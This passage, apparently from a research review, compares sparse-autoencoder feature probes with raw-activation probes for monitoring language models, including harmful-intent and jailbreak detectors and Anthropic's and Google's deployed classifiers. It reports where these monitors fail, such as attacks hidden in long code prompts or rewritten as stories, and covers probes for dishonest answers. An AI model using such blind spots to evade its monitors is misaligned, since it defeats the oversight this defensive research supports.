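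The paper's 113 datasets include questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether ChatGPT wrote a passage. Most of the experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used only logistic regression on the SAE features, but on the raw activations they also tried logistic regression after compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks.

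Someone who already has these five methods mainly wants to know whether feature probes would improve their results as an extra option. Kantamneni and colleagues measured this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with feature probes among the options and once without:

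gain = test AUROC of the method picked with feature probes available − test AUROC of the method picked without them

Suppose logistic regression on activations scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test data, while a feature probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone choosing between them by validation score would pick the feature probe and lose 0.02 on the test data. Choosing by validation score also prevents a common mistake. A researcher who tries many SAEs and many values of k, then reports whichever did best on the test data, will often see an advantage that is only luck.

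With 1,024 balanced training examples, a feature probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature probes as an option slightly lowered the average result. The researchers had expected this, because plentiful labels make it easy to find the right direction in raw activations. They designed four harder conditions in which they thought an SAE might help.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Average result |
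|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows | No gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | Quiver of arrows | No gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | One feature probe against logistic regression | Feature probe worse |
| Distribution shift | Altered test prompts for 8 datasets | One feature probe against logistic regression | Feature probe worse |

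The researchers dropped the quiver for the last two conditions because the validation data would have been misleading there. Validation scores are also nearly useless with a handful of examples, since several methods get everything right. The researchers broke such ties in favour of the SAE, so at the smallest sizes the results for the quiver with feature probes mostly reflected the performance of the feature probes, which still showed no average gain.

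The results for standard conditions, scarce data, imbalance and noise also held on Llama 3.1 8B, though feature probes did noticeably better on a few datasets there. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer ones gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEBench now includes a version of this test, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), so developers can check whether later designs do better.

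### Letting the baseline read every token

All of those probes used only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had found that features had an advantage when they used max-pooling, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried it too, on a random sample of 60 datasets with k = 128. The share of datasets on which feature probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2 per cent with the last token to 19.6 per cent with max-pooling.

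But the baselines in that comparison still used one token while the feature probes used all of them. Since max-pooling works poorly on raw activations, the researchers gave the baseline an attention-pooled probe instead:

score = sum over tokens t of a_t (v · x_t)

a_t = exp(q · x_t) / sum over tokens s of exp(q · x_s)

The probe has two learned directions, q and v. The first sets how much weight each token gets, and the second measures the property at that token. Suppose a prompt has five tokens, and v · x_t is 6 at the third token and 0 elsewhere. A plain average over the tokens would give a score of 1.2. If q · x_t is 4 at the third token and 0 elsewhere, that token gets 93 per cent of the weight and the score is about 5.6. The probe finds the relevant token without an SAE and has only twice as many weights as an ordinary linear probe.

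When both sides could choose between last-token and pooled probes, the feature probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. So more than half of the improvement from pooling had come from comparing a probe on the whole prompt with a probe on one token. However, the percentages fit counts of only 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, which suggests that some of the 60 datasets were not counted and that the attention probe removed only five wins.

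The researchers also tried Gallifant and colleagues' binarisation, which made the feature probes worse.

### A living-room feature that failed in French

The task in one of the datasets is to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single Gemma Scope feature does this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its automatically written description, about living rooms and parlours in houses or apartments, also fits the task. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test prompts into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

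Feature probes can also fail under distribution shift because they include irrelevant features. To test this, the researchers took the eight best features for each of three tasks. They had one language model describe the features and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then dropped the least relevant features. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and didn't help on the third. Those gains are much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the problem was with the relevant features themselves.

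The case also weakens the argument that feature probes are safer because people can read them. Anyone reading the description "mentions of living rooms" would reasonably expect the feature to work in French. But descriptions are based on the text where someone has looked at the feature, so they can be wrong on other text. The feature that did best on the French prompts, with an AUROC of 0.65, was described as being about laboratory equipment, and the language model had ranked it last.

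Still, the failure may be specific to this SAE. Kantamneni and Engels attributed the poor results on translated text to Gemma Scope's mostly English training data. Goodfire's SAE, trained on English and Japanese, did better than raw activations on Rakuten's real messages. Three of the eight shifted datasets are translations. In the early post, feature probes clearly lost only on those three, but in the full paper they were also weak on two others, one about politicians and one about logical entailment.

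### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Few of the 113 datasets concern safety. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published work that addressed safety more directly. They tested whether a probe could recognise harmful intent in a user's prompt when the prompt contained a jailbreak absent from its training data. They expected that a probe on a few relevant features would not depend on the wording of particular jailbreaks.

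The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, some with jailbreaks added, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The training set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous request. The shifted test set used other sources of prompts and two jailbreaks held out of training. Its disguised harmless prompts were also different, such as requests to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. A probe that only responded to dangerous words would have raised false alarms on these disguised prompts. There were 4,046 prompts in the training set and 3,850 in the shifted set, and a prompt counted as harmful whether or not the model would have refused it.

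A raw-activation probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on shifted prompts. The best single SAE feature didn't separate the training prompts well. A probe on about 20 SAE features was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the raw-activation probe on shifted ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

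They then fitted an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This probe had as many weights as the raw-activation probe, so any difference in performance had to come from what the SAE had changed or left out. The probe on reconstructions scored only 0.002 AUROC lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the shifted set, so testing on familiar prompts alone would have missed nearly all of the loss. On the shifted set, the raw-activation probe misranked about one harmful–harmless pair in a thousand, and the probe on reconstructions misranked about one in twenty.

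The public SAEs for this model were trained on web text and similar material formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs lacked features specific to chat, so they fine-tuned them on conversations, including the model's replies. This closed about half the gap between feature probes and the raw-activation probe. The loss from reconstruction under shift fell less, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped mostly by aligning features better with harmful intent, and less by recovering information that the SAEs had discarded.

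Training a new SAE entirely on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning. So did resetting some features before fine-tuning, in case the SAE had no room for new ones. The researchers also added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times, and found no significant difference. This last result suggests that training the SAE on more relevant text may not be enough to produce a harmful-intent feature. It doesn't test reserved features, because the SAE was trained on the prompts without their labels.

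The raw-activation probe's near-perfect score left other methods at most 0.001 of room for improvement, so the experiment could show that an SAE does worse but had no real chance of showing that it does better. Fomin's test on unfamiliar datasets left more room for improvement, but the feature probe still did worse. The raw-activation probe in the Google DeepMind study also benefited somewhat from the SAE, because the researchers had used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts.

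After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour and flawed datasets.

### Was the comparison fair?

The choice of layer may have favoured raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. A concept might have its own feature at layer 12 but be spread over dozens at layer 20, where a probe limited to 16 features would miss weak signals that a raw-activation probe can combine. Using validation data to choose the best layer for each method on each task would be fairer. Nobody knows how much this would change the win rates, though using 128 features should already compensate for much of the spreading.

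Defenders of SAEs can also blame the particular SAEs tested. *SynthSAEBench* gives them some support, because its SAE features did worse than raw-activation probes even though every concept in its artificial activations is a direction. The problem must therefore be how SAEs work or how people train them, and it might be fixable. The SAEs had 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, which pushes them to mix concepts, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that ratio because they think real SAEs face the same shortage. The gap also partly reflects the scoring, since each raw-activation probe was trained on labels for its concept, while each SAE feature served unchanged as a classifier, with any value above zero counting as a positive prediction.

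Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, makes a different objection, that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce probes that generalise better. On this view, the experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

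Marks would rather test probes whose features a person has read and approved, since readable features are the one thing an SAE offers that raw activations don't. The experiment that dropped irrelevant features was a small version of this, with a language model reading the features instead of a person, and it helped a little on two of the three tasks. Marks also sees a use for interpretability when the labels can't distinguish between two explanations. For example, a model might give the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the user believes, and these could be the same on every question people know how to label. A raw-activation probe trained on those questions could learn either one.

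Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied to Marks that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if a simple probe can do it and they can't. Nanda would have been satisfied with a feature probe that came close. The size of the gap suggested that the SAE hadn't found the right concepts, either because it was a poor SAE or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model.

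Smith and colleagues take that last possibility seriously. Whether a request is harmful depends partly on the values of whoever writes the labels, and the model may have no compact representation that matches them. Even a perfect SAE would then have no feature for harmful intent, and a raw-activation probe would succeed by adding up many related concepts. But if the labels were that arbitrary, the probe's success on prompts from other sources would be surprising. The researchers suspect a mixture of causes, including directions missing from the SAE and features that track accidental differences in the training data just as well as real signs of harm.

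If the model's notion of harm differs slightly from people's, SAE features might be better at predicting what the model will do than at matching people's labels. A reader in the discussion with Marks suggested testing this by using them to predict whether the model will refuse a request. The Google DeepMind experiment couldn't show this advantage because its labels, by design, didn't depend on whether the model refused.

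### With only a few positive examples

Raw-activation probes also need labels, and examples of serious misbehaviour may be very rare. Most tests of scarce data reduce both classes together, but a company monitoring a mostly well-behaved model would have a few bad examples and an almost unlimited number of good ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*.

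In one task, probes on Gemma 2 9B had to detect spam, with 1,750 ordinary emails as negative examples. In the other, probes on Llama 3.3 70B had to detect dishonest answers, with 340 honest answers as negative examples. An answer counted as dishonest only if the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally and then incorrectly under pressure, so the probes couldn't succeed just by detecting when the model didn't know the answer. The researchers compared 13 kinds of probe, including linear and attention probes on raw activations and probes on 1,024 SAE features.

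With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives instead of only as many as there were positives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain nearly vanished. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to new data. When the spam probes classified text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031 at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. A monitor has to work at a low false alarm rate, so the drop in recall may matter more than the gain in AUROC.

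Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made results worse on average, apparently because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style, but SAE probes kept improving. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family tended to need fewer positive examples, with some exceptions.

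These results make the need for labels less of an obstacle, but they support probing in general more than probing raw activations, because the headline gains are averages over the best probes of any kind. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern language model, and the researchers warn that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on a new and subtle kind of misalignment.

### Probes in deployed classifiers

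Anthropic and Google have both built raw-activation probes into the systems that guard their models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's design, the simpler of the two. It is a linear probe for detecting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while Claude is writing its answer. Its input is the activations from every layer, joined into one vector. They estimate that a similar probe on Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier as small as Gemma 3 4B would still need about 8 billion.

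The labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful conversation often begins innocently, and an ordinary loss would train the probe to find harm in those innocent opening words. SCAR's labels for whole prompts have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, which gives z̄_t at position t, and weight the loss at each position by

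w_t = exp(z̄_t) / sum over positions s of exp(z̄_s)

Positions where the probe detects no harm then have almost no effect on training. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large effect, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to block an answer. The averaging prevents a single odd token from setting off the alarm. Leaving out either change let more attacks through, as did using fewer layers.

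On about 7,000 conversations from people trying to break Claude's safeguards, the probe missed about 1.4 per cent of successful attacks, nearly as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made somewhat different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier. During a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent 5.5 per cent of conversations to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a large classifier on everything. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system and found one serious vulnerability.

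Google DeepMind had more trouble with simple probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on much harder prompts. Some had up to a million tokens, mostly code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. They also had Gemini rewrite attacks as natural parts of a story.

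| Classifier | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on ordinary long prompts (%) | Story attacks missed (%) | Weighted error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe in 10-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

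Averaging dilutes a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, and attention pooling can do the same. The important token got 93 per cent of the weight in the five-token example, but would get about 0.006 per cent among 900,000 tokens with the same values, and the score would fall from 5.6 to about 0.0004. Taking the highest moving average catches the request but gives harmless text many more chances to cause a false alarm. The best compromise used attention within windows of 10 tokens and kept the highest result. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

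Kramár and colleagues found that combining their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which handled the 8 per cent of prompts the probe was least certain about, worked better than using either alone. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. However, the chosen probe missed over 40 per cent of the story attacks, and its attention layer works on activations that a small neural network has already transformed. The near-perfect linear probe in Google DeepMind's earlier study is therefore a poor guide to how well a plain linear probe would work in a product.

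Neither company's paper compares its probes with probes on SAE features, so the deployments show that raw activations work well enough to be useful, but not that an SAE would have done worse. A probe's score also comes without an explanation, which an SAE or a similar tool might provide. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced probe scores in two small models to the features of a tool similar to an SAE. The features that produced the scores were mostly different from those that drove the models' text.

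## What reconstruction training leaves out

Probes on raw activations have usually matched or beaten probes on SAE features, possibly because of how SAEs are trained. The training loss favors reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations. If the difference between harmful and harmless prompts adds little to that variation, an SAE can drop the difference and still reconstruct the activations very well. Adding safety labels to the loss might fix this, depending on what the SAE drops and why.

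### A small direction that separates the classes

Suppose activations vary along only two perpendicular directions. Activations along the first have a variance of 100 and don't differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Along the second, harmful prompts average +1 and harmless ones −1, with a variance of 1 within each class. If the classes are equally common, the total variance along the second direction is 2, half from variation within the classes and half from the gap between their means.

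A probe on the second direction works well. Take one random harmful prompt and one random harmless prompt. With normally distributed values, the difference between them has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so the harmful prompt scores higher with probability Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92 (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). That is the AUROC. What remains of it depends on which direction the SAE rebuilds:

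| Directions rebuilt | Variance explained | Best AUROC from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 98% | 0.50 |
| Only the second | 2% | 0.92 |
| Both | 100% | 0.92 |

An SAE that can afford only one direction will choose the first, and its 98 per cent would look very good in a paper.

Real SAEs have more features than the activation has dimensions, so the choice is rarely that crude. But they can use only a few features at a time, and a penalty on the size of the entries removes weak signals. The penalty reduces each feature's strength by λ/2, or to zero if the feature is weaker than that. With λ = 3, a signal of strength 10 shrinks to 8.5, and a signal of strength 1 disappears, however often it occurs and however well it separates the classes.

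Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more extreme version of the example in real models. Many language models produce a few enormous values at particular tokens, which then attract attention from other tokens whatever the text is about. Because of these massive activations, a single direction carried 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers they studied. Their SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance, yet it left 33 per cent of the variance outside that one direction unexplained. When an SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, the two figures are related by

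unexplained share outside the dominant direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

where w₁ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. If w₁ is 0.999, the usual score understates the error in everything else about a thousandfold.

This doesn't explain the poor results of feature probes on Gemma 2, though. The unexplained share was nearly the same with and without the dominant direction for Gemma Scope, the collection used in the comparison on 113 datasets, and for the public Llama SAEs. The problem was severe in Qwen Scope, a collection for Qwen models, but nearly disappeared when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8 per cent of activations with the most extreme sizes.

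They also tested a repair that needs no labels. They subtracted the dominant direction from every activation, trained the SAE on what was left, and added the direction back afterwards. This reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent for the other models. The average accuracy of probes on 20 features, across four ordinary text classification tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a similarly small change from a different improvement in reconstruction. Across eight tasks, probes on the whole code averaged 93.71 per cent accuracy with the better SAE and 93.69 per cent with the original.

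Probing can also improve when reconstruction gets worse. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the activations before training, rescaling them so that every direction had a variance of 1 and no two directions were correlated. In the two-direction example, whitening would divide the first direction by 10 and the second by only about 1.4. Across their ReLU SAEs, variance explained fell from 0.813 to 0.772, but the accuracy of a probe on the single best feature, averaged over 35 tasks, rose from 0.757 to 0.812. TopK SAEs changed by similar amounts.

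Sarawatula and Klindt still computed the reconstruction error on the original scale, so the error favoured large directions as much as before. The improvement presumably came from giving the encoder and the sparsity mechanism evenly scaled inputs. They report much bigger gains on two other scores for the ReLU SAEs, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* finds those scores too unreliable to use. A better single feature also doesn't mean that the code as a whole holds more information, because it may only be that less of the concept is spread over other features.

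So the situation in the two-direction example can occur, and variance explained is a poor way to detect it. Recovering more variance helps a probe only if the recovered part differs between the classes.

### Rare features

Safety-relevant concepts have a second disadvantage, which is that most text doesn't contain them. Suppose a feature is active with probability p and strength a, and no other feature covers its direction. Adding it to the dictionary reduces the average squared error by

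p · a²

A feature for a common piece of formatting, with p = 0.05 and a = 1, reduces the average reconstruction error by 0.05. A feature for a rare kind of dangerous request, with p = 0.001 and a = 2, reduces it by 0.004, even though it is twice as strong when it occurs. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, the SAE learns the formatting feature because it reduces the error more than twelve times as much.

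*SynthSAEBench* builds this competition into its artificial data. By default, its concept frequencies follow a power law, as researchers think they do in natural text. If the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i, the ten-thousandth is active one ten-thousandth as often as the first. A wider SAE has room for more of these rare concepts, but it still has to learn them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training gradient on an isolated feature's decoder direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error in direction, the dangerous-request feature would get one fiftieth of the correction the formatting feature gets. The paper's remedy is to divide each update by the feature's frequency, which again needs no labels.

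*Position* notes that when too few features are allowed to be active at once, the SAE may ignore some true features and merge others. Merging is a problem for a probe because if one feature covers both chemistry homework and nerve agents, no weight on that feature can separate them.

A probe trained on raw activations avoids most of this because it learns from a different mix of examples. Half of its training set might be harmful prompts, whereas such prompts appeared only once in thousands of tokens in the SAE's training data.

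### A code cannot add information, but it can still help

There is a general argument that feature probes must lose. Let y be the label, x the activation and z the SAE's code. The SAE computes z from x and from nothing else, so z can't contain anything about y that x lacks. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality:

I(y; z) ≤ I(y; x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The best possible classifier on activations is therefore at least as good as the best possible classifier on codes.

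The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, but people use linear probes, and a code can hold less information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Suppose prompts are harmful exactly when the activation along some direction is above 1 or below −1, with both cases equally common. A linear probe on that direction has an AUROC of 0.5. If the SAE has two features, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), it discards all variation between −1 and 1, but a linear probe that sums the features separates the classes perfectly.

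Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that superposition makes this a practical concern. A concept can have its own direction and still be impossible to read accurately with a linear function, because other active concepts interfere. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that linear recovery requires about 20,000 dimensions, while a non-linear method that exploits sparsity requires about 920. A typical activation has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because the formulas omit constant factors, but in the group's simulations the constant for the non-linear method was about 2, which would still keep its requirement well under 4,096.

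The number of labelled examples matters too. *Representation Learning*, a 2012 review, describes image experiments by Coates and Ng in which classifiers on sparse codes clearly beat those on other strong encodings when there were fewer than 1,000 labelled examples per class. The sparse codes contained no more information than the images, but they made the right answer easier to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit in language models, though this is an experimental result about particular SAEs, and no one could have predicted it from the inequality.

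### Jailbreak detection on four models

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) makes the strongest claim that reconstruction training discards safety information. It introduces SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 | −0.237 |
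| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 | −0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 | −0.213 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.051 |

The SAE features did worse on every model. Rahman reports that the gap remained with other layers, wider SAEs and non-linear classifiers, and when the detectors were applied to new datasets.

The Llama 3.1 8B result needs an explanation other than lost information, or at least in addition to it. If an SAE discarded every difference between jailbreaks and harmless prompts, a probe would be guessing, and its AUROC would be about 0.5, not systematically lower. A lower score could be due to chance, since with 100 prompts in each class, a guessing probe would score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the probe may have learned a pattern that reversed in the test data, for instance that jailbreaks are long, when the harmless test prompts happened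 to be longer. In that case, the features did carry information, but it was misleading. A mismatch between the SAE and the activations, such as the wrong layer or scaling, could also ruin the features.

The SAE is unlikely to have lost everything, since Fomin's feature probe did far better on the same model. The gap of 0.391 is therefore a poor measure of what reconstruction discards. The other three gaps, from 0.05 to 0.24, are better evidence.

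 The other three gaps, from 0.05 to 0.24, are better evidence.

Rahman blames the reconstruction objective, based on an analysis of safety-related directions. The second principal component of those directions accounts for 13 per cent of the variance in the reconstructions and 58 per cent in the residuals. The residuals are therefore unusually rich in that component, but the two percentages are shares of different totals. Suppose the SAE reconstructed 90 of every 100 units of variance in these directions. The component would then account for about 11.7 units in the reconstruction and 5.8 in the residual, so the reconstruction would keep roughly two thirds of the component's variance.

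Another of Rahman's results suggests that lost information isn't the only reason probes do worse on SAE features. Probes on the raw activations and SAE features joined together recovered 88 to 106 per cent of the raw-activation probe's performance. Since the joined input includes all the raw activations, any shortfall must have come from fitting the probe, most likely because thousands of extra features made overfitting easier. The same problem could account for part of the gap when the features are used alone.

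Smith and colleagues isolated the effect of reconstruction better. Their probe on reconstructions lost 0.048 under distribution shift, much less than most of the gaps Rahman reported.

### Detecting with activations, explaining with features

Rahman's proposal, InterpGuard, has two stages. A linear probe on raw activations decides whether to flag a prompt. The system runs the SAE only after that decision, then lists the most active features and looks up their published descriptions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out of training, and 98 per cent of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their top ten features.

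The 98 per cent would be more informative alongside the same figure for harmless prompts that the detector wrongly flagged. A question about the history of chemical weapons probably activates safety-related features too, and reviewers most need the explanation to be right for prompts like this.

There is also a tension in the design. If the probe relies on information that the SAE discards, then the SAE's features can't explain the probe's decision. They describe the prompt, which is useful, but a reader could easily mistake that for the reason the alarm went off. A simple calculation shows how much of the score the features account for. Since the activation is the reconstruction plus the residual, the probe's score (before its offset) splits into

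w · x = Σ z_i (w · d_i) + w · b_dec + w · (x − x̂)

where d_i is feature i's decoder direction. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, b_dec adds the same constant for every prompt, and the last term is the part that the SAE can't explain. If two prompts have scores of 5 and the residual supplies 0.2 of one and 4 of the other, a reviewer can trust the list of features for the first prompt and should ignore it for the second.

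### The encoder or the dictionary?

Not every study finds a gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared probes fitted on raw activations, SAE codes and codes from a slower method called DL-FISTA across eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the topic of a news story.

An SAE's encoder computes its code in one pass. FISTA instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation:

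minimise ½||x − Wz||² + λ||z||₁

Here W is the dictionary. The method starts from a code of zeros. It repeatedly adjusts all the entries to reduce the error, then moves each one towards zero, so that small entries become zero. An entry can become nonzero again if the others change. DL-FISTA also learns the dictionary, by alternating between finding codes and updating its directions.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy on Pythia 70M (%) | Accuracy on Gemma 2 2B (%) |
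|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE code | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| DL-FISTA code | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Pythia, a very small model, the SAE's code was exactly as good as the raw activations, although the SAE had trained on only 50,000 tokens. On Gemma it was a point worse. DL-FISTA did slightly better on both models and beat the SAE on all eight Gemma tasks. These tasks concern common properties of text, for which p · a² is large, so it makes sense that an SAE would keep more of the information relevant to them than of the information relevant to jailbreaks.

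DL-FISTA's advantage over raw activations is under 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between training runs on Pythia. On Gemma, 200 rounds with 16,384 features take around 15 billion multiplications per activation, several times as many as the model itself needs for a token. Few people would use that much computation for such a small gain, but the result shows that a code learned without labels need not make a probe worse.

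DL-FISTA replaces both the SAE's quick encoder and its dictionary, and the SAE's poor codes seem to come from the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the two in simulations where they knew the true concepts. When they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, which searches more carefully for the codes, the codes hardly improved. Their correlation with the true concepts stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA with its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The SAE had learned the wrong directions, and a better search could not make up for that. The researchers still blame the encoder in one appendix, but swapping the encoder is the more direct test. TopK SAEs were an exception in small simulations, where their directions were nearly right.

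Work on real models fits this. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that a better search for each activation's code reduced one part of the SAE's error only very slightly.

The simulations also tested new combinations of familiar concepts. A safety monitor needs to generalise to these, because a new jailbreak often combines familiar elements in an unfamiliar way. With 100 concepts, 10 of them active at once, in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA had an accuracy of 0.88 on unseen combinations, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe on the activations. The SAEs did worse than the linear probe. DL-FISTA lost this advantage at larger scales. With 10,000 concepts, it couldn't learn a good dictionary either and fell behind the linear probe. FISTA still had an accuracy of about 0.97 when given the true dictionary, so the activations contained the information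 and only the dictionary learning had failed. There is no public set of natural prompts that withholds combinations in this way, so the tests on Pythia and Gemma used familiar kinds of text.

### What the residual contains

The residual has structure, unlike random noise, so leaving it out could do harm. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation can predict a large part of the SAE's error, which means that the SAE repeatedly misses some of the same structure.

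*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) looks in the residual, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, for evidence that a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into its reconstruction and its residual and trained a detector on each. Detectors trained on the reconstruction did worse than detectors trained on the full activation, and those trained on the residual closed much of that gap. The residual detectors did better than the reconstruction detectors in all ten combinations of model and SAE. Differences in length, vocabulary or activation size didn't explain the pattern, and neither did chance, which the researchers checked by shuffling the labels.

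The p · a² formula may explain this result, because the trace of one memorised document is about as rare as a feature can be. The result also matters for editing, because switching off SAE features to remove a model's memory of private documents may leave evidence of them in the residual, where a detector can still find it.

A fixed SAE can still keep enough information to help defend a model against jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) compares a model's SAE features on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, selects the features that change, and uses them to steer the model. Across four models and thirteen attacks, this defence balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that work on raw activations.

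However, the features it relies on may have little to do with harm. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the selection on one 8B model and found that 21 of the 25 selected features responded to a token's position or resembled the attention-attracting signals behind massive activations. Steering with those 21 gave substantial protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks, while steering with the other 4, which responded to content, did almost nothing. It is still unclear why the 21 features work, but the defence's success doesn't show that the SAE has kept the model's concept of harm.

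### Which losses labels could repair

A label term helps most directly when reconstruction training leaves out a useful direction because it is small. If the code has room for only one of the two directions described earlier, choosing the second instead of the first raises the squared error by 98 and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to about 0.36. The label loss would need a weight of about 290 to change the choice, or about 2.9 if the error is divided by the total variance. SCAR and G-SAE scale the error in roughly that way and give the label loss a weight of 1, which wouldn't be enough here. They don't need a larger weight because they reserve a feature for the concept, so the other features can reconstruct the first direction while the reserved one learns to predict the labels.

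Labels can also help an SAE learn a rare concept, though part of the benefit comes from collecting the examples. If half the SAE's training data contained the dangerous request, p would rise from 0.001 to 0.5 and the saving from 0.004 to 2, even with no label in the loss. In practice this is less reliable than the formula suggests, since Smith and colleagues saw no significant gain from adding their probe's training prompts to the SAE's data. A label loss would at least train the SAE directly on the distinction people care about.

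Training the SAE on safety labels can't fix other losses. If the activation at a given layer and token doesn't contain the information, no SAE training can add it. A label for harmful requests doesn't protect evidence of deception or memorised documents, and it may displace some of that evidence, since adding labels in ClasSAE more than doubled the unexplained variance. Massive activations can be handled without labels by removing or rescaling one direction.

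New combinations of concepts are a harder problem. In a toy case, Barin-Pacela and colleagues represented three concepts in two dimensions and trained on only two of the three possible pairs. Even SAEs trained with full supervision failed to reconstruct the third pair, while sparse coding recovered all three concepts. An SAE trained on labels from known jailbreaks may likewise fail on new ones.

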